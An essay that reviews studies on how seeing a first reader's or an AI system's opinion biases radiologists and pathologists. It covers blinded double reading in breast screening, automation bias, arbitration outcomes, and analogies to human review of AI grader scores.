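The small difference in cancers found could easily be due to chance. The positive predictive value of a recall, which is the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without it. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a clear result. With these included, sensitivity was about 82.5% in both groups, and specificity was slightly higher with blinding (96.89% against 96.68%). Blinding was therefore associated with fewer needless recalls and no measurable drop in cancers found.

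### Whether blinding caused the difference

The first row of the table casts doubt on whether blinding caused these results. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, though no second opinion existed yet. Centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff or served women with different risks. In the raw figures, first readers recalled 4.9% fewer women with blinding, and the final recall rate was 4.7% lower, so the final gap was no larger than the gap before the second reading.

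Cooper and colleagues mention two other possible explanations. First readers may decide differently when they know that a colleague will see their opinion, or years of independent reading may have trained them to be more selective. In either case, blinding would have lowered recalls for a reason other than preventing copying.

Six centres, with 179,573 women, used both blinded and unblinded reading, so differences in population and local policy matter much less when comparing the two methods there. In these centres, the odds of a final recall were about 12% lower with blinding, close to the model's estimate for all 43 centres. Differences between centres are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. However, readers at these six centres chose the setting themselves, and those who prefer to work blind may also be more selective about recalls. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding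 but do not claim to have proved that it caused the improvement.

The evidence for copying is stronger than the evidence for better outcomes. Blinded second readers agreed less often with the first reader's decision to recall a woman, even though first readers recalled fewer women with blinding, and those women should on average have looked more suspicious. A general reluctance to recall women does not explain the drop in agreement, because blinded second readers did not recall fewer of the women whom the first reader had cleared.

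### How false agreement bypasses arbitration

When a second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the harm comes from the case skipping arbitration. In England, a woman whom both readers recall normally goes for further tests, although some centres also review agreed recalls. In the blinded group, the readers disagreed on 36 of every 1,000 women, and arbiters recalled about 8 of those 36, assuming that all the agreed recalls stood. A doubtful case that the first reader recalled therefore had roughly a one in four chance of ending in recall if the second reader disagreed, and was almost certain to end in recall if the second reader agreed.

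When second readers could see the first opinion, first readers recalled 39,407 women. If those second readers had disagreed with the recalls as often as blinded readers did, an estimated 2,200 more women would have gone to arbitration. Arbiters would probably have spared most of them further tests.

Deference also seems to depend on seniority. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from a Scottish service with 11 readers. Second readers could not see the first opinion unless they chose to reveal it. Pairs agreed more often when the more experienced reader went first. Reading order would not affect agreement if the two readers worked independently, so this suggests that junior readers were deferring to senior ones. The evidence is indirect because the records didn't show who had looked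 at the first opinion.

The Scottish researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two readers always agree. A pair of readers with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer women per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4, so a second reader who copies the first opinion reduces a screening service's arbitration work.

de Vries and colleagues found no significant relation between agreement and the rates of recall or cancer detection. That is some reassurance, but they had 712 cancers spread over 81 pairs of readers and no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, so they could have missed a moderate harm. They suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers in order to learn from their colleagues. This seems sensible as training, provided that the service doesn't count the trainee's verdict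 as an independent one. They also expect an AI's opinion to influence the people who see it, as later experiments with radiologists have tested.

### When every disagreement leads to a recall

A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, whose 2015 results Cooper and colleagues use for comparison, found the opposite effect on recalls. It covered 87,487 mammograms from a screening programme in the south of the Netherlands that alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading. This design avoids the main weakness of the English study, because the comparison doesn't depend on which centres or readers prefer blinding. The programme had no arbitration and recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed.

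Blinding second readers to the first opinion raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3% and the programme's sensitivity from 76% to 83%. Cancers found between screenings fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women, but false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (2015) reports that blinded reading also led to more biopsies, including more with benign results.

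The rule for disagreements explains why blinding raised recalls in the Netherlands and lowered them in England. Under the Dutch rule, a woman recalled by the first reader goes to hospital whatever the second reader thinks, so copying matters only when the first reader has cleared a woman and the second suppresses a doubt about her. That removes a recall, and occasionally the woman has cancer. Under the English rule, when the second reader copies a recall, the arbiters have no chance to clear the woman, so copying adds recalls. In the example of a thousand transcripts, copying likewise had opposite effects on false alarms under the two flagging rules.

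This explanation holds only if Dutch second readers copied their colleagues' all-clears, which English readers apparently did not do. A Dutch second reader who doubted a colleague's all-clear sent the woman to hospital on that one opinion, while an English reader only passed the case to an arbiter. Readers may well hesitate more to disagree under the Dutch arrangement, but neither study tested this.

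The Dutch team later estimated the effect arbitration would have had in their programme. For each disagreement, a third reader decided after the fact whether to recall the woman. Cooper and colleagues report the results, shown here beside those of the original rule.

| Reading method and rule for disagreements | Recall rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded, all disagreements recalled | 3.3% | 83% |
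| Unblinded, all disagreements recalled | 2.9% | 76% |
| Blinded, third reader decides | 2.2% | 76% |
| Unblinded, third reader decides | 2.3% | 73% |

With a third reader, blinding slightly lowered recalls instead of raising them, as in England. The positive predictive value was also higher with blinding, at 31.2% against 27.5%. However, the third reader's decisions didn't affect patients, and the team didn't test whether the differences between blinded and unblinded arbitration were statistically significant.

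The table also shows how much a service loses by choosing a rule without considering blinding. Blinded reading with a third reader had about the same sensitivity as unblinded reading without one, but needed roughly a quarter fewer recalls. Arbitration by a third reader lowered sensitivity under both reading methods, so a programme whose priority is to avoid missing cancers would still prefer blinded reading with a recall whenever the two readers disagree.

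Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured what a blinded second reader contributes under that rule. Of 99,013 women screened in the same part of the Netherlands, first readers recalled 2,928, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612 women, including 82 with cancer who would all have been missed if the second readers had copied the first readers' all-clears.

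Of the extra recalls, 13% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls. The additional invasive cancers were also more often of the least aggressive grade (59% against 40%), so some might never have harmed the woman. Coolen and colleagues still considered the extra recalls acceptable. The region has since switched from unblinded to blinded double reading, according to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management*.

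### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Joann Elmore of the University of California, Los Angeles, led a randomised trial of how a first opinion influences pathologists. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), 149 specialists in skin pathology assigned each of 18 biopsies of moles and possible melanomas to one of five diagnostic classes, from benign to the more advanced invasive melanomas.

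At least a year later, the same specialists received the same slides without knowing they had seen them before, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. For a random selection of the slides, they also saw another doctor's real diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own earlier one. For the other slides, the researchers told them only that no earlier diagnosis was available.

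This control group is needed because pathologists often change their minds about a difficult slide without prompting. Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 52% more likely than the control group to move to a more severe class, and those who saw a milder diagnosis were 38% more likely to move to a milder one.

According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, even participants whose original diagnosis had been right were almost twice as likely to replace it with a more severe one if they saw such a diagnosis from a colleague. Elmore thought it understandable that more severe first opinions had a stronger influence than less severe ones, since doctors worry about missing something.

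Most dermatopathologists prefer to see the first diagnosis when they give a second opinion. Even participants who had described themselves as "not at all influenced" by earlier diagnoses showed a similar pattern of shifts. An organisation therefore can't rely on its reviewers to report whether they copy the first opinion.

The trial showed participants only opinions that contradicted their own, so it could not measure how useful an ordinary first opinion is. Many first opinions are right, and seeing one may correct a mistake. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, compared blinded and unblinded arrangements on 100 skin biopsies, using 225 specialists. In the blinded arrangement, three specialists diagnosed a biopsy independently. In the unblinded one, the second specialist saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier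 diagnoses. The final diagnosis was the majority view, or the middle of the three classes if all three specialists differed. The reference standard was the consensus of three leading experts.

Single specialists were right 65.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 69.2% with three blinded opinions and 69.9% with three unblinded ones, so blinding made no real difference to the accuracy of the final diagnosis. This is the best evidence that seeing an earlier opinion doesn't always make experts do worse. The most likely explanation is that seeing other opinions corrected about as many errors as it spread.

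Blinding did reduce agreement among the three specialists, including when the final diagnosis was wrong. All three chose the same class in 49.9% of blinded readings and 59.8% of unblinded ones. When the final diagnosis was wrong, they were unanimous in 19.0% of blinded readings and 29.9% of unblinded ones.

Blinding would therefore give a laboratory that re-examines every split case a second chance to catch more of its errors. The accuracy figures don't include this benefit, because Kerr and colleagues settled split cases by a fixed rule rather than further review. A wrong but unanimous diagnosis gets no second look, and unanimity also makes people more confident. Third specialists in the unblinded arrangement rated their confidence about half a point higher on a six-point scale when they agreed with both colleagues.

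For one invasive melanoma of the most serious class, 7 of 16 unblinded trios reached a diagnosis at least two classes too mild, and two of those seven trios were unanimous.

Kerr and colleagues suggest combining the two arrangements by having the second doctor make a diagnosis blind and then discuss the case with the first doctor if they disagree. The second doctor can still learn from what the first one noticed, but only after recording an independent opinion.

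In an AI evaluation, the expert could likewise record a verdict on a transcript before opening the grader's score and reasons. The expert could then revise the verdict, but the original would stay in the log, and any initial disagreement would go to arbitration even if the revised verdict agreed with the grader's.

An evaluator whose experts already see the grader's scores could test for copying by hiding the scores on a random half of the transcripts. Choosing the transcripts at random would avoid the doubt that self-selected blinding raised in the English study. The evaluator should measure agreement separately on the transcripts the grader flagged and those it passed. In the English data, blinding changed overall agreement by only 0.2 percentage points but changed agreement on the first reader's recalls by 5.6 points.

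## Radiologists reading with AI advice

Many radiologists now see the output of an AI system before they make the final decision. The system marks suspicious areas on a scan or gives the probability of a disease. The best-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them. Experiments have found that radiologists make this error and also the opposite one, giving good advice too little weight.

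### Wrong suggestions under an AI's name

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors choose the next step in care (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

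| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They resisted wrong suggestions from the AI better than the other readers did, but still misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

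If the rates in the table apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced readers classified about 62% of them correctly, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups fell below that because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and also rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

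The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience. It can't show how many errors the advice caused, because every reading came with a suggestion and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. These features could bias the result in either direction. Readers may take less care when nothing is at stake, but they also have more reason to distrust a system that errs so often.

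In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. This suggests that false alarms sway experienced readers less, but the groups were too small to settle the question.

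The problem may have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which fits with how human readers of mammograms and biopsies anchor on each other's judgments.

### When the AI marks nothing

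An AI can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's public breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked every region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 false alarms.

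On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (10 cancers) without AI to 39% (5 or 6 cancers) with it. Taib and colleagues think the readers searched less thoroughly when the AI had not highlighted the right place. The eye-tracking data support this only weakly. With AI, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, a small change compared with the fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

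False alarms had the opposite effect. When the AI had wrongly marked something, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers wrongly recalled fewer women. This is possibly because the marks carried scores, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report on the study, describes a normal mammogram with three AI marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

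The AI round always came second, so its results also include any effect of seeing a case again. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists other limitations that the researchers acknowledge: they tested one company's software, the set contained few cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked, and the readers had little experience working with AI.

Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had a more favourable result. Radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The two studies' results are compatible, because a narrower search helps when the AI marks the right place and hurts when it marks nothing. The overall effect depends on how often the AI misses a cancer that the reader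 would have found. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. The results from Taib's test set therefore don't mean that AI support makes screening worse.

In an AI evaluation, a transcript that the automated grader did not flag is like a mammogram that the AI did not mark. Evaluators who sample unflagged transcripts should therefore mix them with flagged ones and hide which are which.

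### A large experiment with chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice helps radiologists on average, using 227 professionals and the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. In a two-by-two design, radiologists saw a chest X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

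The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave probabilities for a range of findings but did not use the clinical history, which contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. That history can matter a great deal. For example, a white patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes an infection more likely.

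The researchers used three versions of the experiment because each has a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once, so nobody could remember a case, but the researchers couldn't compare one person's readings of the same X-ray. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

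For the reference standard, five chest specialists from Mount Sinai estimated the probability of each finding for every patient after seeing both the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with these specialists.

The main analysis covered two broad findings, abnormal patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the finding gets a higher score than one without it. The AI reached 0.85, and statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones raised this to 0.88.

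The radiologists didn't achieve this gain. With the X-ray alone, their probabilities differed from the reference standard by 0.226 on average. Clinical history reduced this error by 0.009, or 4%. AI predictions raised it by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it. They also took 4% longer per patient with the AI.

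The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. AI advice improved radiologists' performance when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and worsened it when the probability was in the middle range. The advice also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

Some of these results depend on the reference standard. When Agarwal and colleagues built it from the judgments of other participants instead of the five specialists, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The benefit of clinical history also disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. The specialists had read the history, so radiologists who read it too had an extra reason to agree with them. But an X-ray-only standard has the opposite bias, because it counts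 anything a radiologist learns from the history as an error. The result for AI advice is more robust, ranging from a small gain of 0.006 to a loss of 0.019 in the alternative analyses.

### Combining two opinions in odds form

Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing gain with a model of how people update their beliefs. The model uses odds, which are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, which is large when the evidence is much more likely with the finding than without it.

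Suppose a finding is as likely to be present as absent, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The radiologist's reading of the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4, and the AI's prediction alone would do the same. If the two signals are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. If both rest entirely on the same shadow in the image, the AI's prediction adds nothing to the radiologist's reading, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

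Suppose a radiologist ignores the overlap but halves the AI's weight on the log scale, multiplying by 2 (the square root of 4) instead of by 4.

| How the radiologist combines the signals | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, signals truly independent | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Full overlap, counted correctly | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| AI's weight halved, full overlap ignored | 4 × 2 = 8 to 1 | 89% |

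This radiologist gives the AI less weight than their own reading but is still overconfident, because the correct probability is 80%. Discounting the AI's advice only partly corrects for counting the same shadow twice.

The general formula is

log(final odds) = d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading) + b × log(factor from the AI).

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation neglect" for cases where b is smaller than d, and "signal dependence neglect" for cases where people treat overlapping information as independent. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. A version of the model in which radiologists ignored the overlap fit the data much better than versions in which they allowed for it. This part of the analysis was not preregistered and uses only the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with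 and without AI.

Underweighting alone can't explain why advice sometimes did harm. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight, but handles the overlap correctly and gives their own reading full weight, moves in the right direction but not far enough. Any decision they change as a result is justified by the evidence. Ignoring the overlap, however, can push a radiologist in the wrong direction.

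For example, suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, a radiologist's own estimate is 40%, and the AI gives 30%. Compared with the 15% base rate, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the finding and multiplies the odds by about 2.4. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves up to 47%, even though the AI's figure is lower than their own. If both were responding to the same shadow, the AI's lower figure was a reason for the radiologist to lower their estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI's predictions lay between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

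The model also explains why the average effect was near zero. In about 25% of assessments, a person who ignores the overlap moves in the right direction without overshooting, and the radiologists' error fell by 0.095 in those cases. In about 22%, such a person moves in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the remaining 52%, the person moves in the right direction but may overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. These changes almost cancel when weighted by how often each case occurs.

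An expert who reviews an AI grader's scores could easily make the same mistake. If a transcript contains one rude sentence, the grader and the expert may both rate the transcript as harmful because of it. Their agreement is then little evidence that the rating is right, but the expert is likely to feel more certain after seeing the grader's score.

### Deference and underweighting together

Dratsch's radiologists seemed to trust the AI too much and Agarwal's too little, but the two studies judged trust by different standards. Dratsch and colleagues counted radiologists' errors when the AI's advice was wrong, where any reliance on it is harmful. Agarwal and colleagues compared the weight radiologists gave the AI across all cases with the weight its accuracy justified. A radiologist can rely on the AI too little overall and still repeat many of its errors. Dratsch's less experienced readers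 did something similar when they accepted most of the wrong suggestions but rejected a fifth of the right ones.

The form of the advice probably matters too. CheXpert gave probabilities, many of them uncertain, while the simulated system gave a single category after ten correct answers in a row, so a reader might reasonably have believed it was almost infallible. Advice that seems very strong can change a decision even when the reader gives the AI little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks the advice multiplies the odds of a finding by 99. With Agarwal's low weight of 0.26 on the AI, an initial estimate of 40% would still rise to about 70% and reverse the decision.

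The weight also varies with the task and conditions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, participants moved on average about halfway from their first assessment to the AI's recommendation. The AI's influence grew under time pressure. Evaluators should therefore not assume that their reviewers weigh AI advice as Agarwal's radiologists did, especially close to a release deadline.

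### Giving each case to the AI or to a person

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. This is a form of routing, in which the AI's prediction determines whether the AI or the radiologist decides the case.

To find the best division, the researchers estimated how well each of the three options performs at every level of AI prediction, counting each reading by a radiologist as a $10 cost. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist with AI advice. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. For abnormal patches in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should be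 involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, they would be given the prediction in many more cases.

The calculation treats one finding at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that routing may change how people behave. A radiologist who receives only the doubtful cases can infer that the AI was unsure. With routing, nobody would notice if the AI's confident predictions became less accurate. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that updates to an AI system or to the mammography device can change the AI's performance without experienced users noticing. She recommends regular tests on a separate set of local cases.

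Although the experiment was artificial, in that the radiologists entered probabilities with a slider and their answers affected no patients, their accuracy matched that of the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. Bonuses for accuracy also made no detectable difference. The choice of measure matters more than the artificial setting. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data as yes-or-no judgments on 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it, so AI advice may have helped slightly.

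A more serious objection is that the participants had only instructions and 50 example cases to learn how the AI behaved. Martin found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI. This suggests that teaching people to judge their own reliability might help, although the study found only an association and didn't test any training. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied longer use, following 389 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. This change is hard to interpret, because they may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking it as carefully.

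Teaching people about AI doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, and those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the damage.

CheXpert also dates from 2019, and newer systems can give more help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with a newer AI system, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with AI. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, had found a larger gap between the AI alone and assisted physicians. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it. The newer trial shows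 that AI advice can clearly improve clinicians' work, but neither trial found complementarity, because assisted clinicians never outscored the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion holds for generative AI.

### Recording a verdict before seeing the advice

A popular way to keep experts from anchoring on the AI's answer is to have them record their own judgment before they see it. The radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the predictions, and could then revise it.

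Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's flags made the radiologists more independent of the AI. They reported 65% of the findings it had flagged, against 71% for radiologists who saw the flags from the start. The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%, so the researchers could also compare findings just below and just above that threshold, where the AI's confidence was almost the same. A flag raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by about 24 percentage points when the radiologist saw it from the start, and by 11 points when the radiologist had already recorded a diagnosis.

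Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice didn't clearly improve accuracy, which was 90% for radiologists who did so and 91% for the others. The AI alone reached 94%. For findings on which experts seldom disagree, recording first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. At face value, these figures imply that recording first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, but the groups were too small for a precise estimate.

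After committing to their own judgments, the radiologists hardly used the AI's advice. They changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than the group who saw its predictions immediately. But the procedure took no extra time, with a median of 139 seconds per image compared with 152 for the other group.

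Other experiments suggest that order alone doesn't make people good at combining opinions. In Agarwal's third version, radiologists assessed every patient without AI before seeing its predictions, and the advice helped no more than in the other versions. *From Tool to Teammate* found no significant overall difference between consulting the AI first and second, although clinicians who consulted it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. That AI was about as accurate as the best assisted clinicians, so anchoring on its answer would usually have helped them.

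The case for having experts record a verdict first is therefore strongest when someone else will combine the two opinions. Doing so shows an AI evaluator more clearly where the grader and the expert disagree, and it takes little extra time. But the evaluator shouldn't expect the expert to fix the remaining errors after seeing the grader's score, since Fogliato's radiologists kept about 95% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI. A fixed rule or a third person has to settle those cases.

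## AI as the second reader, with people settling disagreements

A screening service can use AI as an independent second reader instead of showing its advice to a radiologist. One person reads the mammogram, the AI reads it separately, and experienced readers arbitrate when the two disagree. The first reader can't anchor on the AI's answer, but the arbitrators make the final decision on anything that only the AI flagged.

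*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on the records of 50,000 women from two National Health Service (NHS) screening centres in London. Two people had read each woman's mammograms years earlier. The human arm of the study used both of their decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second with that of an AI system from Google, whose staff were among the study's authors. The AI could not process 8.7% of cases, for example because the woman had breast implants, and the final analysis covered 45,602 women.

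One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case in which either reader recommended recalling the woman. Working in pairs, 22 accredited readers made new decisions in all 8,732 resulting arbitrations across the two arms. In the AI arm, each pair looked at the current and any previous mammograms, and then at the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. They did not see how confident the AI was in each box.

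The reference standard was any breast cancer diagnosed within 39 months. This included 352 cancers found at the original screening, 136 found between screenings (interval cancers), and 235 found at the next round three years later. Counting the later cancers makes every sensitivity figure look low, but it shows whether the AI could have found them earlier.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5% respectively. The AI arm was therefore noninferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a preset margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous for specificity, since a five-point drop would have meant more than 2,200 extra false alarms among the women without cancer, but the observed specificity was slightly higher in the AI arm.

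### More arbitration, less reading

The AI halved the number of initial human readings and raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The rise was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the other, which already arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a saving of about 34%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same AI at five NHS services, estimates a saving of 32%.

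According to Kelly and colleagues, the human second readers at both London centres could see the first reader's opinion, which tends to produce agreement. The AI had no access to that opinion, so some of the extra arbitrations probably arose because its reading was independent.

The amount of arbitration also depends on the AI's threshold for recommending a recall. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at the same two services in 2023 and 2024, using thresholds based on older mammograms. It recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers made the thresholds stricter after about two weeks. A service using the original settings would have sent its arbitrators a very large number of false alarms.

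### What arbitration removed

The next table follows the cancers through the process. "Before" counts a woman as recalled if either of the two judges flagged her for recall.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
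| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because these are the cancers that the original readers caught. The next two rows show what the AI contributed. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers and the human arm had flagged 51. After arbitration, the counts were 31 and 21, so the AI arm's lead fell from 73 cancers to 10.

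Kelly and colleagues had modelled the same change without real arbitrators, counting the cancers that would be sent on for arbitration or further tests. They projected that cancer detection would rise by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues measured 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

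Arbitration removed false alarms, as intended, but it also removed cancers that were only found later, at about the same rate. In the AI arm, about 27% of the women without cancer whom either judge had flagged were still recalled after arbitration, compared with 25% of the flagged women with later cancers. In the human arm, the shares were 40% and 41%. Of the flagged cancers that the original screening had found, about 93% were still recalled after arbitration in each arm. The arbitrators were therefore very good at recognising cancers that human readers had already found, but apparently no better than chance at telling later cancers from harmless findings.

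One would expect this pattern if the arbitrators had the same blind spots as the first reader. When only the AI flagged a woman, a trained person had already looked at her mammogram and seen nothing that justified a recall. The arbitrators had similar training and looked at the same image.

### The 93 dismissed cancers

Warren and colleagues examined 93 women with cancer whom the AI had recalled but the arbitrators had not. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. In Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI in these cases. That description is too harsh on the arbitrators. For 84 of the women, specialists outside the arbitration panels had marked where the cancer was, so the researchers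 could compare that location with the area the AI had flagged.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One cancer, but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| Only the wrong places | 36 |

In the last group, the AI recommended recalling a woman who did have cancer, but it had marked something else in the image. The arbitrators looked at the marked area and correctly dismissed it. Even if they had recalled her, the clinic might have examined that area, found it harmless and sent her home reassured.

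A recall could still have helped some of these women, because a clinic that examined the whole breast might have found a cancer near the spot the AI wrongly marked. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI flagged an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88.0% of the time and the exact spot 58.1% of the time.

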